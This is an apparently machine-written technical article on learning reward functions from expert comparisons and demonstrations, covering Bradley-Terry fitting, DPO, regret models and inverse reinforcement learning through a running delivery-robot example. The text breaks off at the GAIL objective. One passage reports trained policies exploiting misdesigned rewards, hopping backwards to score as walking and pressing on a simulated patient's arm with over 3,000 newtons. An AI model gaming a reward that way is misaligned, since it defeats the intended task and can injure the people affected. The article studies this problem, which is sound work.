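# Learning reward functions from expert preferences for reinforcement learning, and when this beats imitation

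## What an expert can provide: demonstrations, comparisons and rewards

Reward learning refers to machine-learning methods for tasks whose goal nobody has managed to write as a formula. A person who knows the task supplies examples or judgements, a program fits a numerical score to them, and the system then searches for behaviour that scores highly. Imitation is a simpler alternative in which the system copies the person's actions without representing the goal. Engineers use both to train robots, game-playing programs and language models, often one after the other in the same system.

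### States, actions and rewards

Both methods deal with sequential decisions, in which each choice affects later situations. The field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), describes an agent (the system that chooses) interacting step by step with an environment (everything else). At each step the agent observes a state, which is the information it has about its situation, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a single number, the reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In each state s, it assigns a probability π(a|s) to every available action a. In current systems a neural network usually computes these probabilities.

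The aim is a high total over the whole attempt, since an action with a poor immediate reward may open the way to better ones. This total is the return, G. For a task that ends after T steps it can be a plain sum, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T. Often later rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward matters, and as γ approaches 1 distant rewards count almost in full. Discounting also keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end.

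Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with a high expected return by trial and error. Nobody labels the correct action, so the program tries actions, observes the returns that follow, and shifts the policy towards the actions that led to high returns. It also has to keep trying actions it has little experience of, because one of them may be better.

A delivery robot starts in the bottom-left square of an empty grid with five rows and five columns. It must bring a parcel to the bottom-right square, moving one square up, down, left or right at each step. The customer wants the parcel soon, so the true reward is −1 for every move until arrival, the same scheme that Sutton and Barto give for a robot escaping a maze. The straight route along the bottom row takes four moves, so its return is −4, the highest possible.

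Even here the reward is easy to get wrong. Suppose the engineer gives +1 on arrival and 0 otherwise, without discounting. Every route that arrives then has a return of 1, so the reward does not favor shorter routes. Sutton and Barto set an exercise in which a maze robot trained this way stops improving and the student has to work out why. Discounting with γ = 0.9 fixes the problem, because a four-move trip then has a return of 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 and an eight-move trip has a return of 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48.

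### Why the reward is often missing

Most tasks are harder to score than a parcel run. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of sensor readings such as camera pixels and joint angles, and it is unclear which function would identify a well-scrambled egg. A robot trained on a rough approximation may score well while leaving the egg raw. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that office work such as answering emails or running a business also comes with no score, and that the user's understanding of the objective is largely implicit.

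In practice, engineers have chosen rewards by trial and error. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), researchers behind eight publications on self-driving described how they had arrived at their rewards. In all eight cases, they had written a weighted sum of attributes and then changed the weights or the attributes by hand until the trained car drove acceptably. This procedure tests the reward only in situations the designer thought to check. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues observe that a reward that works in the designer's training scenarios can produce unwanted behaviour elsewhere, such as on a new type of terrain.

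Language models can now design rewards by writing reward code, training a policy on it, and revising the code after looking at the result. Their rewards often far outperform human-written ones on benchmarks, but the benchmarks may not measure the right thing. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares such methods on tasks that include walking and crawling for a simulated humanoid. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the two human raters judged all nine unnatural. To check that this was not a quirk of training, the researchers scripted two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both reached comparable reward. The study is small, but it doesn't take more raters to establish that hopping backwards is the wrong way to walk. In a simulated care task, a policy that scored well at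 scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

### What the expert can supply instead

An expert who cannot write the reward may still be able to perform the task. A demonstration is a recording of someone doing so, usually stored as a list of states with the action taken in each. Suppose the demonstrator steers the delivery robot by remote control on three trips and, out of habit, takes a needless detour each time, going up the left-hand side, across, and down the right-hand side. The detours go up two, three and four rows, so the trips take eight, ten and twelve moves and yield 30 pairs of state and action in total. None of the pairs comes from the three squares directly between start and goal.

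The expert can also judge attempts made by someone or something else. In a comparison, the expert picks the better of two attempts. Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a task description of one or two sentences, then showed them pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. The contractors took three to five seconds over an average pair, and could also call the clips equal or impossible to compare. The researchers found comparisons easier to give than numerical scores in some domains. But each answer carries little information, at most one bit when the expert must choose one of the two. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) notes this limit of binary preferences, and adds that full demonstrations can be slow and difficult to provide.

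Ranking m attempts from worst to best gives m(m−1)/2 pairwise comparisons at once. The customer who receives the parcels could rank the robot's three trips with a stopwatch, without knowing how to steer the robot.

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) define six forms of feedback. Besides demonstrations and comparisons, they include ratings on a scale of one to ten, corrections of a flawed attempt, descriptions of how good certain kinds of state and action are, and preferences between such descriptions. They generated all six artificially from known rewards, and no single form performed best in all ten test environments. They also turned demonstrations into comparisons by treating each demonstration as preferable to a random attempt, so data collected in one form can be used in another.

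### Three routes to a policy

**Copying the demonstrations.** Behavioural cloning treats the recorded actions as correct answers and trains the policy to reproduce them. The procedure in Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, is ordinary supervised learning: collect the demonstrations, choose a model, choose a measure of error, and minimise it. One common measure is

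L = −Σ log π(aᵢ|sᵢ),

which is small when the policy gives high probability to each action aᵢ that the demonstrator took in state sᵢ. When the policy is a language model and the demonstrations are example answers, the usual name is supervised fine-tuning.

On all three recorded trips the delivery robot went up from its first square, so the clone goes up. Two rows higher, one trip turned right and two carried on, so a clone that matches these frequencies turns right a third of the time. A perfect copy averages ten moves, as the demonstrator did. L does not include arrival time, so a thousand more recordings of the same habit would make the copy more faithful but no faster. Similarly, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization* that if half of all people believe a misconception, a useful language model should know about it but should not assert it in half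 its answers.

One approach is to estimate a reward function from the expert's data and then run reinforcement learning on the estimate. Leike and colleagues describe this as separating what to achieve from how to achieve it. If the data are comparisons, the estimate usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which converts the difference in reward between two options into the probability that the expert prefers one of them. If the data are demonstrations, the usual method is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour.

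The ranking of the robot's trips (eight moves better than ten, ten better than twelve) fits the reward "every move costs one". A robot that optimises this reward will try squares that no demonstration visited, and can discover the four-move route. But the same ranking also fits the reward "cross on the third row, and lose a point for each row above it", and optimising that gives the eight-move detour again. Without the ranking, the robot is less likely to find the shorter route. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, object that inverse reinforcement learning typically seeks a reward under which the demonstrations look nearly optimal. Applied to the delivery robot, such a method would infer a reward that favours the detour.

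A learned goal also helps when the system reaches an unfamiliar situation. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) gives the example of learning from a very talented Go player. A system that only imitates the player may reach a losing position unlike any in its training set and have nothing to copy. If it has instead inferred that the aim is to win, it can practise from such positions and find out what works.

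**Fitting the policy directly to the comparisons.** Rafailov and colleagues showed that a system can learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Take a prompt for which the expert preferred answer A to answer B. Their method, direct preference optimisation or DPO, computes the margin

m = β log[π(A)/π_ref(A)] − β log[π(B)/π_ref(B)]

and adjusts the policy to reduce −log σ(m), where σ is the logistic function. The reference policy π_ref is normally the model as it stood before this training, and β controls how strongly the method holds the new policy to it. Training thus makes A more probable and B less so, relative to where the model started. Each β log ratio plays the part of a reward, so the policy contains an implicit reward function.

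DPO takes less computation and is simpler to run, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes its training as more stable. There are versions of DPO for robotics, and *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) tests both reward-based and direct methods within one framework. Basic DPO does not explore by drawing new attempts from the policy during training, so a delivery robot trained this way would come to favour the eight-move trip over the twelve-move one without ever driving along the bottom row.

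### Doing a task and judging it

A system that only copies demonstrations needs an expert who can do the task well, but a system that learns from comparisons needs only someone who can tell good attempts from bad. Most people can recognise a good backflip, for example, but very few can perform one. Christiano and colleagues had such cases in mind, including robots with many joints and bodies so unlike ours that no human could steer them through the task.

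Leike and colleagues base their research programme on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the right behaviour, a property commonly called the generation-verification gap. They present this as an intuition and acknowledge exceptions. When the output is just a yes or no, checking the answer can be as hard as finding it, though they expect checking to be easier again if the user also asks for an explanation.

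Expert judgements also have limits. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the two raters largely agreed on whether a robot had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) but agreed much less on whether it had done so naturally (0.54). Their completion ratings correlated strongly with the benchmark score for simple manipulation tasks (0.78), but only weakly for the care tasks (0.36) and the humanoid (0.26). Contact force and forward speed are hard to see on video. An expert who judges by eye will miss contact forces that a pressure sensor would have detected, and a reward fitted to those judgements will not account for them either.

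### What it means to outperform imitation

The claim that a system "beats imitation" can refer to three different bars, all measured in true return:

- the return of a policy cloned from the same demonstrations;
- the demonstrator's average return;
- the return of the best single demonstration.

For the delivery robot, the demonstrator's average is −10 and the best demonstration scores −8. A perfect clone also averages −10, but clones make mistakes, and a clumsy one might average −14. A new policy that averages eleven moves beats that clone but does worse than the demonstrator. One that averages nine moves beats the demonstrator's average but not the best demonstration. Only the straight route, or a six-move trip that climbs a single row, beats all three. In tasks that involve chance, the best demonstration may be partly due to luck, so the best score tends to rise as the demonstrator records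 more attempts.

True return is hard to measure when the reward is being learned because no one has written one. On standard benchmarks, Christiano and colleagues hid the known reward from the learner and used it only for scoring. For new behaviours, they stated the goal in plain language and had a person judge how well the trained system met it.

The two methods also use different inputs. Rankings contain information that the cloned policy never received. Reinforcement learning also needs many attempts, which are easy to run in a good simulator but, as Gammelli and colleagues warn, can be costly or unsafe on a physical robot. The question is when, given what an expert can show and what an expert can judge, a policy trained on an inferred reward earns a higher true return than one trained to copy, and which of the three bars it clears.

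## Fitting a reward function to comparisons

An expert who compares two attempts says which is better but not by how much, while reinforcement learning needs a number for every step. To learn a reward function from these comparisons, a program starts with a guess, uses it to predict the expert's preferences, and corrects it where the expert chose otherwise. The guess is usually a neural network that takes a state and an action and returns a predicted reward r̂(s, a). Its weights start out random, so its first predictions don't reflect the expert's preferences.

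### From two attempts to a probability

The data consist of pairs of attempts, or of short clips from attempts, with a record of which one the expert preferred. If the expert prefers A to B, the record is μ_A = 1 and μ_B = 0. If the expert calls them equal, both are ½. The program then adds up the predicted rewards over the k steps of each attempt:

R(A) = r̂(s₁, a₁) + r̂(s₂, a₂) + … + r̂(s_k, a_k)

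It does the same for B, and the Bradley-Terry model turns the difference between the two sums into a probability:

P(A ≻ B) = exp R(A) / [exp R(A) + exp R(B)] = σ(R(A) − R(B))

Here A ≻ B means the expert prefers A, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952 to derive rankings from paired comparisons. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. A reward difference of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

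The cross-entropy loss measures how badly the predictions fit the answers:

loss = −Σ [μ_A log P(A ≻ B) + μ_B log P(B ≻ A)]

The sum runs over all the pairs, and training adjusts the network's weights to make it smaller.

Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2.0 for A and 1.0 for B. The difference is 1.0, so the model gives a probability of σ(1.0) = 0.73 that the expert prefers A. If the expert does, this pair adds −log 0.73 = 0.31 to the loss. If the expert prefers B, it adds −log 0.27 = 1.31. A model that always gave a probability of 50% would add 0.69 either way.

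People also choose the wrong option by mistake. Christiano and colleagues assumed that the judge answers at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers favour A, so the probability becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05 = 0.71. This hardly changes the result for this pair, but it matters a good deal when the two rewards are far apart. If A leads by 10 points and the judge picks B by mistake, the plain formula gives a loss of 10 for that one answer, and training will distort the reward to reduce it. The error term caps the loss at −log 0.05, or about 3.

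### What one update changes

The delivery robot makes two four-move clips from its starting square. In clip A it goes up once and then right three times, and in clip B it goes up twice and then right twice. Clip A ends two moves from the customer and clip B ends four moves away, so the customer prefers A. The predicted sums are again 2.0 and 1.0. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the reward function be a table with a separate entry for each move from each square.

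The slope of the loss is −(1 − 0.73) = −0.27 with respect to R(A) and +0.27 with respect to R(B). With a step size of 0.1, the rewards of the three moves that occur only in A therefore rise by 0.027 each, and those of the three that occur only in B fall by the same amount. The opening move, up from the starting square, occurs in both clips, so the two changes cancel and its reward stays the same. The new sums are 2.08 and 0.92, the predicted probability rises to 0.76, and the loss drops from 0.31 to 0.27.

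If the customer had preferred B, the same six entries would have moved by 0.073 each in the opposite direction. The rewards change more when the customer's answer is less expected.

The update credits every move in the winning clip equally, including wasted ones. Further comparisons have to correct this. If a wasteful move appears about as often in losing clips as in winning ones, its reward changes little overall, while the reward of a useful move gradually rises. A neural network uses the same weights to produce the reward for every square, so raising the reward of one move also changes the reward of similar moves, including some that no expert has judged. The learned reward can therefore be used to score new attempts, but the loss doesn't measure whether those scores are right.

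### What comparisons leave undetermined

Adding 5 to every entry in the robot's table raises the total reward of both four-move clips by 20, so the difference between them is still 1.0 and every prediction stays the same. The offset of the reward therefore cannot be determined from comparisons between clips of equal length.

The offset is harmless if every attempt lasts equally long, since all returns shift together, but deliveries vary in length. The robot's true reward is −1 per move, and adding 2 makes it +1 per move, so the best policy becomes driving around forever without delivering the parcel. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the same kind of example and report that reward learning did catastrophically badly in their grid worlds until they added a workaround. Comparing whole trips helps, because adding 2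 per move gives an eight-move trip 16 extra points and a ten-move trip 20. This changes the predicted preference, so the customer's answers carry some information about the offset.

When the data compare two language model answers to the same prompt, any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt cancels, so the comparisons can't determine that part either. A score of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another is therefore no evidence that the first answer is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, advises either imposing a normalisation or using the learned reward only for relative comparisons.

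The fit determines the scale of the rewards, since doubling them all changes the example's sums to 4.0 and 2.0 and its probability to 0.88. That scale reflects how consistent the judge is. A judge who picks the better clip 88% of the time produces rewards twice as far apart as one who picks it 73% of the time, even if both want the same thing. Multiplying every reward by a positive number does not change which policy is best, but the scale matters once an engineer weighs the reward against something else, such as a KL penalty. If the judge never errs, the loss keeps falling as the rewards grow, so something other than the data has to limit their size.

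A judge who never errs can reveal less about rewards than one who sometimes does. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that wins a prize or loses 10 with equal chance. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 and a mistake if it is 9. A perfectly consistent judge who compares outcomes ranks the prize first, nothing second and the loss last in both cases, so the rankings don't show whether to gamble. In the Bradley-Terry model, information about the size of reward differences comes from how often the judge prefers the outcome with the lower reward.

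Christiano and colleagues fixed the offset and scale of the predicted rewards by normalizing them to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation before using them to train the policy. They also no longer let behaviour, such as a robot falling over, end an attempt early, because an early ending provides information about the task. Every attempt then had the same length, so the offset added the same amount to each total and did not change their ranking.

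### From backgammon to deep networks

The idea of learning a score from choices is much older than its use with deep networks. Tesauro (1989), in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*, applied it to a neural network for backgammon. His previous network had learned from numerical scores for individual moves. Producing these scores is slow because the expert has to rate even the moves that nobody would consider, and he argued that experts in many fields do not think in scores. It is easier to record the expert playing. The chosen move counts as better than each of the alternatives, so a single recorded decision yields about twenty comparisons.

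A network that takes in two positions and outputs the better one can produce inconsistent rankings, such as a above b, b above c, and c above a. Tesauro ruled this out by building the network from two mirror-image halves. Each half saw only one position and reduced it to a single number, and the network compared the two numbers. Because numbers have a consistent order, the comparisons did too. Today's reward models have essentially this design.

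On the largest and hardest category of positions, the new network chose the same move as Tesauro 65% of the time, up from 58%, using about 300 weights instead of 8,000. Its win rate rose from 59% to 64% against Gammontool, a commercial program, and from about 35% to 42% against Tesauro, who had taught it.

The method spread to other games. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2018) report in *Comparison Training for Computer Chinese Chess* that Tesauro used it to tune some of the weights in the chess computer Deep Blue, and that it was also used to train Bonanza, the program that won the 2006 world computer championship in shogi (Japanese chess). Their own Chinese chess program learned from a million positions in expert games and won 86.58% of its games against a version with the same features and hand-tuned weights. These programs searched several moves ahead and applied the learned score to the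 positions they found, rather than just picking the move that looked most like an expert's.

Around 2011, robotics researchers began asking people to compare a robot's own attempts. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011), the robot demonstrates a policy and the expert ranks it against earlier ones. The robot then updates its estimate of how good each policy is and uses that estimate to build the next candidate. The same group's *APRIL* (2012) was motivated by swarms of robots, whose behaviour an expert can often rank but hardly demonstrate. Also in 2012, Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues set out a general framework for reinforcement learning from preferences.

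Also in 2012, Aaron Wilson and colleagues replaced whole attempts with short segments. They scored each segment by its distance from an unknown target policy, which they inferred with Bayesian statistics, and tested the method on artificial answers drawn from their own model. Christiano and colleagues, who adopted this way of asking for preferences, were unsure whether the method would work with real people. In the early systems, researchers also chose the reward's features by hand. For the delivery robot, these might be distance to the customer and number of turns, with a weight for each. This keeps the number of unknowns small, but the reward cannot depend on anything the researcher left out.

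### The algorithm of Christiano and colleagues

Christiano and colleagues dropped the hand-coded features and had deep networks compute the reward directly from what the system observed. Such networks need far more data, so the researchers collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group. This took less than ten times as much human time because people judged short clips instead of whole attempts. Longer clips were more informative than short ones, but less informative per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what they were looking at. The researchers therefore chose the shortest length beyond which judging time grew in proportion to clip length.

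Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more predicted reward.
2. The program cuts pairs of clips from these attempts and sends them to a person.
3. The reward networks train on all the answers collected so far, and the policy receives the updated rewards.

The first comparisons show a robot flailing about under an untrained policy, so the reward networks learn which kinds of flailing are preferable but very little about walking. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that no earlier comparison covers, and the person has to judge those as well. The program asks for comparisons most often at the start, halving the rate each time the number of steps doubles. Because the reward keeps changing while the policy trains, the researchers chose policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy's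 action probabilities directly and had coped with changing rewards before.

The reward is the average output of several networks, three by default. Each trains on its own random resample of the comparisons, with about 37% of the data held back to check for overfitting. The program normalises each network's output separately before averaging. The disagreement between networks also gives a rough measure of uncertainty, since they tend to differ more where there is less data.

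### How the error falls with more comparisons

Liu and colleagues show that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting it to comparisons is a logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features. Standard theory for logistic regression then implies that, if the features are fixed and the judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, the typical error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

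If the reward has a single feature with a true weight of 1, and every pair differs by one unit of it, the standard error of the estimated weight is about 0.23 after 100 comparisons, 0.11 after 400 and 0.02 after 10,000. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. The total error also grows roughly with the square root of the number of features. This matters for language models, whose reward is often a weighted sum of numbers from the network's last layer. According to Liu and colleagues, LLaMA 7B, a fairly small model, has 4,096 such numbers, and LLaMA 70B has 8,192. Engineers usually train the rest of the network as well, in which case the simple formula no longer applies.

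Some comparisons reveal more about the reward function than others. If the two options differ by x in some feature and the expert prefers the first with probability p, the answer adds p(1 − p)x² to the information the data provide about that feature's weight. For a given x, a pair that experts split 99 to 1 adds about a twenty-fifth as much as a pair they split evenly. When x is zero, the answer adds nothing, so if all the clips have the same number of turns, no number of comparisons will reveal how much turns matter.

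### Choosing which pairs to ask about

Some comparisons are more useful than others, so it makes sense to select which ones to ask about. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, used each reward network to predict the person's answer for every pair, and asked about the pairs where the predictions differed most. On some tasks, this led to worse performance than choosing pairs at random. They call their method a crude approximation, and would have preferred to estimate how useful each answer would be. One plausible reason for the failures is that the networks' predictions can differ on clips that have no bearing on the policy, such as two ways of falling over.

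*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) describes a more principled method called volume removal. The program keeps a probability distribution over the possible feature weights. It then searches for two attempts such that whichever one the person prefers, the choice would rule out a large share of those weights. For a robot arm with many joints, this search can get stuck on a pair that is better than similar pairs but from which the program still learns little about what the person wants. The person also finds such a pair hard to judge.

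Palan and colleagues' solution was to begin with demonstrations, which narrow down the plausible weights. The demonstration also stays in the question as a third option, so that the person sees at least one sensible attempt. Whenever the person prefers a generated attempt, it replaces the demonstration. In simulation, this method took fewer questions than asking for preferences alone. In a study with 15 people and a real robot arm, participants judged that the method had learned what they wanted better than inverse reinforcement learning had. Demonstrations alone can mislead even when they are accurate. For example, Palan and colleagues cite a finding that people do not want their self-driving cars to drive as aggressively as they do.

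### Judging by regret

If people do not judge clips by their summed reward, collecting more comparisons or choosing them better will not help. Knox and colleagues argue that people often do not. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In the other, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward because it ends before anything bad happens, but most people would surely prefer the second.

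Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let V*(s) be the highest return available from state s. If actions have predictable results, then

regret(A) = V*(start of A) − [R(A) + V*(end of A)]

and the probability of preferring A becomes σ(regret(B) − regret(A)). A clip without mistakes has a regret of zero.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a delivery vehicle that loses 1 point for each move and gains 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Suppose the vehicle is five moves from the destination, so the best available return is 45. In clip A, it drives two squares in the wrong direction and picks up a coin. In clip B, it drives two squares towards the destination.

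| Clip | Summed reward | Best return available at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: two moves away, one coin | −1 | 43 | 3 |
| B: two moves closer | −2 | 47 | 0 |

Judged by summed reward, A is the favourite, with a probability of 0.73. Judged by regret, its probability is 0.05.

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught 50 people the rules and rewards of such a game and collected 1,812 preferences. The regret model predicted these preferences with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for a coin toss. Its loss was still not far from that of a coin toss, so much of what people did remains unexplained. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always led to near-optimal policies, but with fewer than 100, the regret model did so more often. The researchers had collected part of the data specifically to help the summed-reward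 model. Without that part, the summed-reward model led to policies that did worse than acting at random.

The two models give identical probabilities if both attempts begin in the same state and run to the end of the task, and actions have predictable results. Ranking the robot's complete trips avoids the conflict between the models.

The regret model has a weakness too, because it assumes that the judge recognises the best behaviour on sight. Knox and colleagues admit that this holds less well when the judge has less expertise. A judge who does not know the best route can hardly measure how far a clip departs from it. Their game was a fair test in this respect, because they designed it so that bad moves were easy to spot and the best ones were not.

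*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains why methods based on summed reward can work even if people judge by regret. In that case, the fitted function estimates the advantage, which is how much return an action gives up compared with the best action in the same state. For the delivery robot, a move towards the customer has an advantage of 0 and a move away has an advantage of −2. Using these numbers as rewards leaves the best policy unchanged and makes it easier to find, because the best move in each square is the one with the highest immediate reward. But if estimation errors put a few moves that form a loop slightly above zero, the robot can earn more by circling than by delivering.

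*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) uses the regret model to learn a policy without a reward function. In a version of reinforcement learning that also rewards randomness in the policy, the advantage of an action equals a constant times the logarithm of its probability under the best policy. Replacing the advantage in the regret model with this term gives a loss that trains the policy directly on comparisons. The substitution also fixes the offset, because the probabilities of all actions in a state must add up to one.

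Another option is to change how people judge clips. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught one group of ten people to compare clips by summed reward and another group of ten to compare them by regret. Both groups' answers moved towards the model they had learned. Fitting the regret model to answers from the regret-trained group produced near-optimal behaviour more often than fitting it to answers from untrained people, but training in summed reward produced no similar improvement. When people moved to a different game, only the summed-reward training still influenced their answers. People trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect that working out regret in an unfamiliar game had tired them. Rewording the question takes less effort than training people and also shifted answers, but the effect was reliable only for some combinations of model and game.

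## Inferring a reward function from demonstrations

Unlike a comparison, which ranks one attempt above another, a demonstration records a single attempt. A program can therefore learn a reward from it only by assuming something about how the demonstrator chooses. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the demonstrator picks actions that lead to a high return.

### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

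Ng and Russell (2000) gave the problem its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*: given a policy, find a reward function under which no other policy earns a higher return. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains their condition for tasks with a finite number of states. Let a₁ stand for the demonstrator's action in each state. The demonstrator's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

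(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward of every state. P₁ and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving between states under a₁ and a. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the demonstrator's expected return from each state. Multiplying it by P₁ − P_a gives the difference in expected return between the states a₁ leads to and those a leads to. The condition therefore means that the demonstrator could not gain by choosing differently at any step.

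If R is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and the condition holds whatever the demonstrator did, because every policy has zero return and is therefore optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that no single experiment can rule out a constant reward.

The condition also rules out the delivery robot's true reward from the start, because the straight route earns more under that reward than any recorded trip does.

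### Margins and feature counts

Ng and Russell avoided the all-zero reward by preferring rewards that separate the demonstrator's action from the next best one by a wide margin. They capped the size of the rewards so the margin couldn't grow without limit, and added a penalty that pushes most rewards to zero. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a 2006 refinement that requires a wider margin over policies that differ more from the demonstrator's. It also reports the main objection to using a margin, which is that it assumes the demonstration is clearly better than the alternatives, although real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor.

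Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to do without the correct reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, R(s) = w·φ(s). For a car, the features might be its lane and its distance from the next car. The return of a policy π is then w·μ(π), where

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

lists how much of each feature the policy accumulates on average. Two policies with the same feature counts have the same return whatever the weights are, so the learner only has to match the demonstrator's counts, μ_E. The algorithm does this in a loop:

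1. Start with a random policy and compute its feature counts.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, stop. Otherwise, run reinforcement learning on the reward with those weights, add the resulting policy to the collection, and return to step 2.

A suitable mixture of the collected policies has feature counts within ε of the demonstrator's. For any weights of length at most one, including the unknown true ones,

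|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The learner's return is therefore within ε of the demonstrator's. This holds with probability 1 − δ given at least 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ) recordings. For k = 15 features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 19,000 recordings. The bound is very conservative. In a driving simulator with 15 features, Abbeel and Ng needed only one two-minute recording for each driving style.

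One of those styles was to hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm gave collisions a positive weight of 0.23, and the learned policy scored slightly higher on the collision feature than the demonstrator (0.133 against 0.117). This driver hit cars on purpose, but the algorithm would have assigned the same weights if a careless driver had produced the same recording by accident.

Syed and Schapire point out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that this guarantee keeps the learner's performance close to the expert's, even when the expert performs badly. If the number of moves is one of the delivery robot's features and the demonstrator averages ten moves, a policy that matches the demonstrator's feature averages will also average ten.

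### Maximum entropy

Usually many distributions over routes match the demonstrator's feature counts. Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). This choice adds the least structure beyond what the data require. When actions have predictable results, it gives a complete attempt τ the probability

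P(τ) = exp R(τ) / Σ exp R(τ′)

where R(τ) is the attempt's return under the learned reward and the sum runs over all possible attempts. Attempts with equal returns are equally likely, and each extra point of return makes an attempt about 2.7 times as likely. The odds of A against B are exp(R(A) − R(B)), just as in the Bradley-Terry model. A demonstration thus counts as a choice among all possible attempts, whereas a comparison is a choice between two.

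To fit the weights, the program computes the feature counts expected under the current reward, subtracts them from the demonstrator's, and adjusts the weights in the direction of the difference. Suppose the delivery robot has five routes, which climb zero to four rows before crossing and take 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12 moves. The only unknown in the reward is c, the points per move. At c = 0 all five routes are equally likely, and the average is eight moves. The demonstrator averages ten, so the program raises c until the predicted average is also ten, at about +0.28. The true value is −1. The fitted model gives the twelve-move route a probability of 46% and the four-move route 5%. Reinforcement learning on this reward would choose the twelve-move route every time and do worse than the demonstrator.

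A demonstrator who averaged six moves would have produced c = −0.28, and reinforcement learning would have found the straight route. Maximum entropy can therefore work despite mistakes if the demonstrator makes them at random and good choices predominate. The needless climb, however, is a habit, so it looks like a preference. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) notes that fitting by maximum likelihood tends to give high rewards to whatever the demonstrator does often, good or bad. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a vehicle whose demonstrated path strays across grass. The learner raises the reward for grass, which changes its routes elsewhere.

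The 2008 formula needs a correction when actions have uncertain results. It treats the environment's randomness as if the demonstrator had chosen it, so it favours risky actions. Ziebart and colleagues published a corrected version in 2010. Rawat and Rust show that the corrected version is nearly identical to a model of choice that economists had used since 1987.

Route planning suits these methods because drivers mostly choose sensible routes. According to Rawat and Rust, Ziebart's group correctly predicted nearly 80% of routes in a held-out sample from Pittsburgh taxi drivers. In 2024 a team fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

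### A discriminator as the source of reward

The original maximum-entropy algorithm solves the whole decision problem again at every update, and it needs to know the probability of every transition. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon avoided both requirements in 2016 with generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL. It trains a second network, the discriminator D, to estimate the probability that a given pair of state and action came from the demonstrator rather than from the policy. The policy then trains by reinforcement learning to make the two indistinguishable:

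min over π, max over D: E_demo[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

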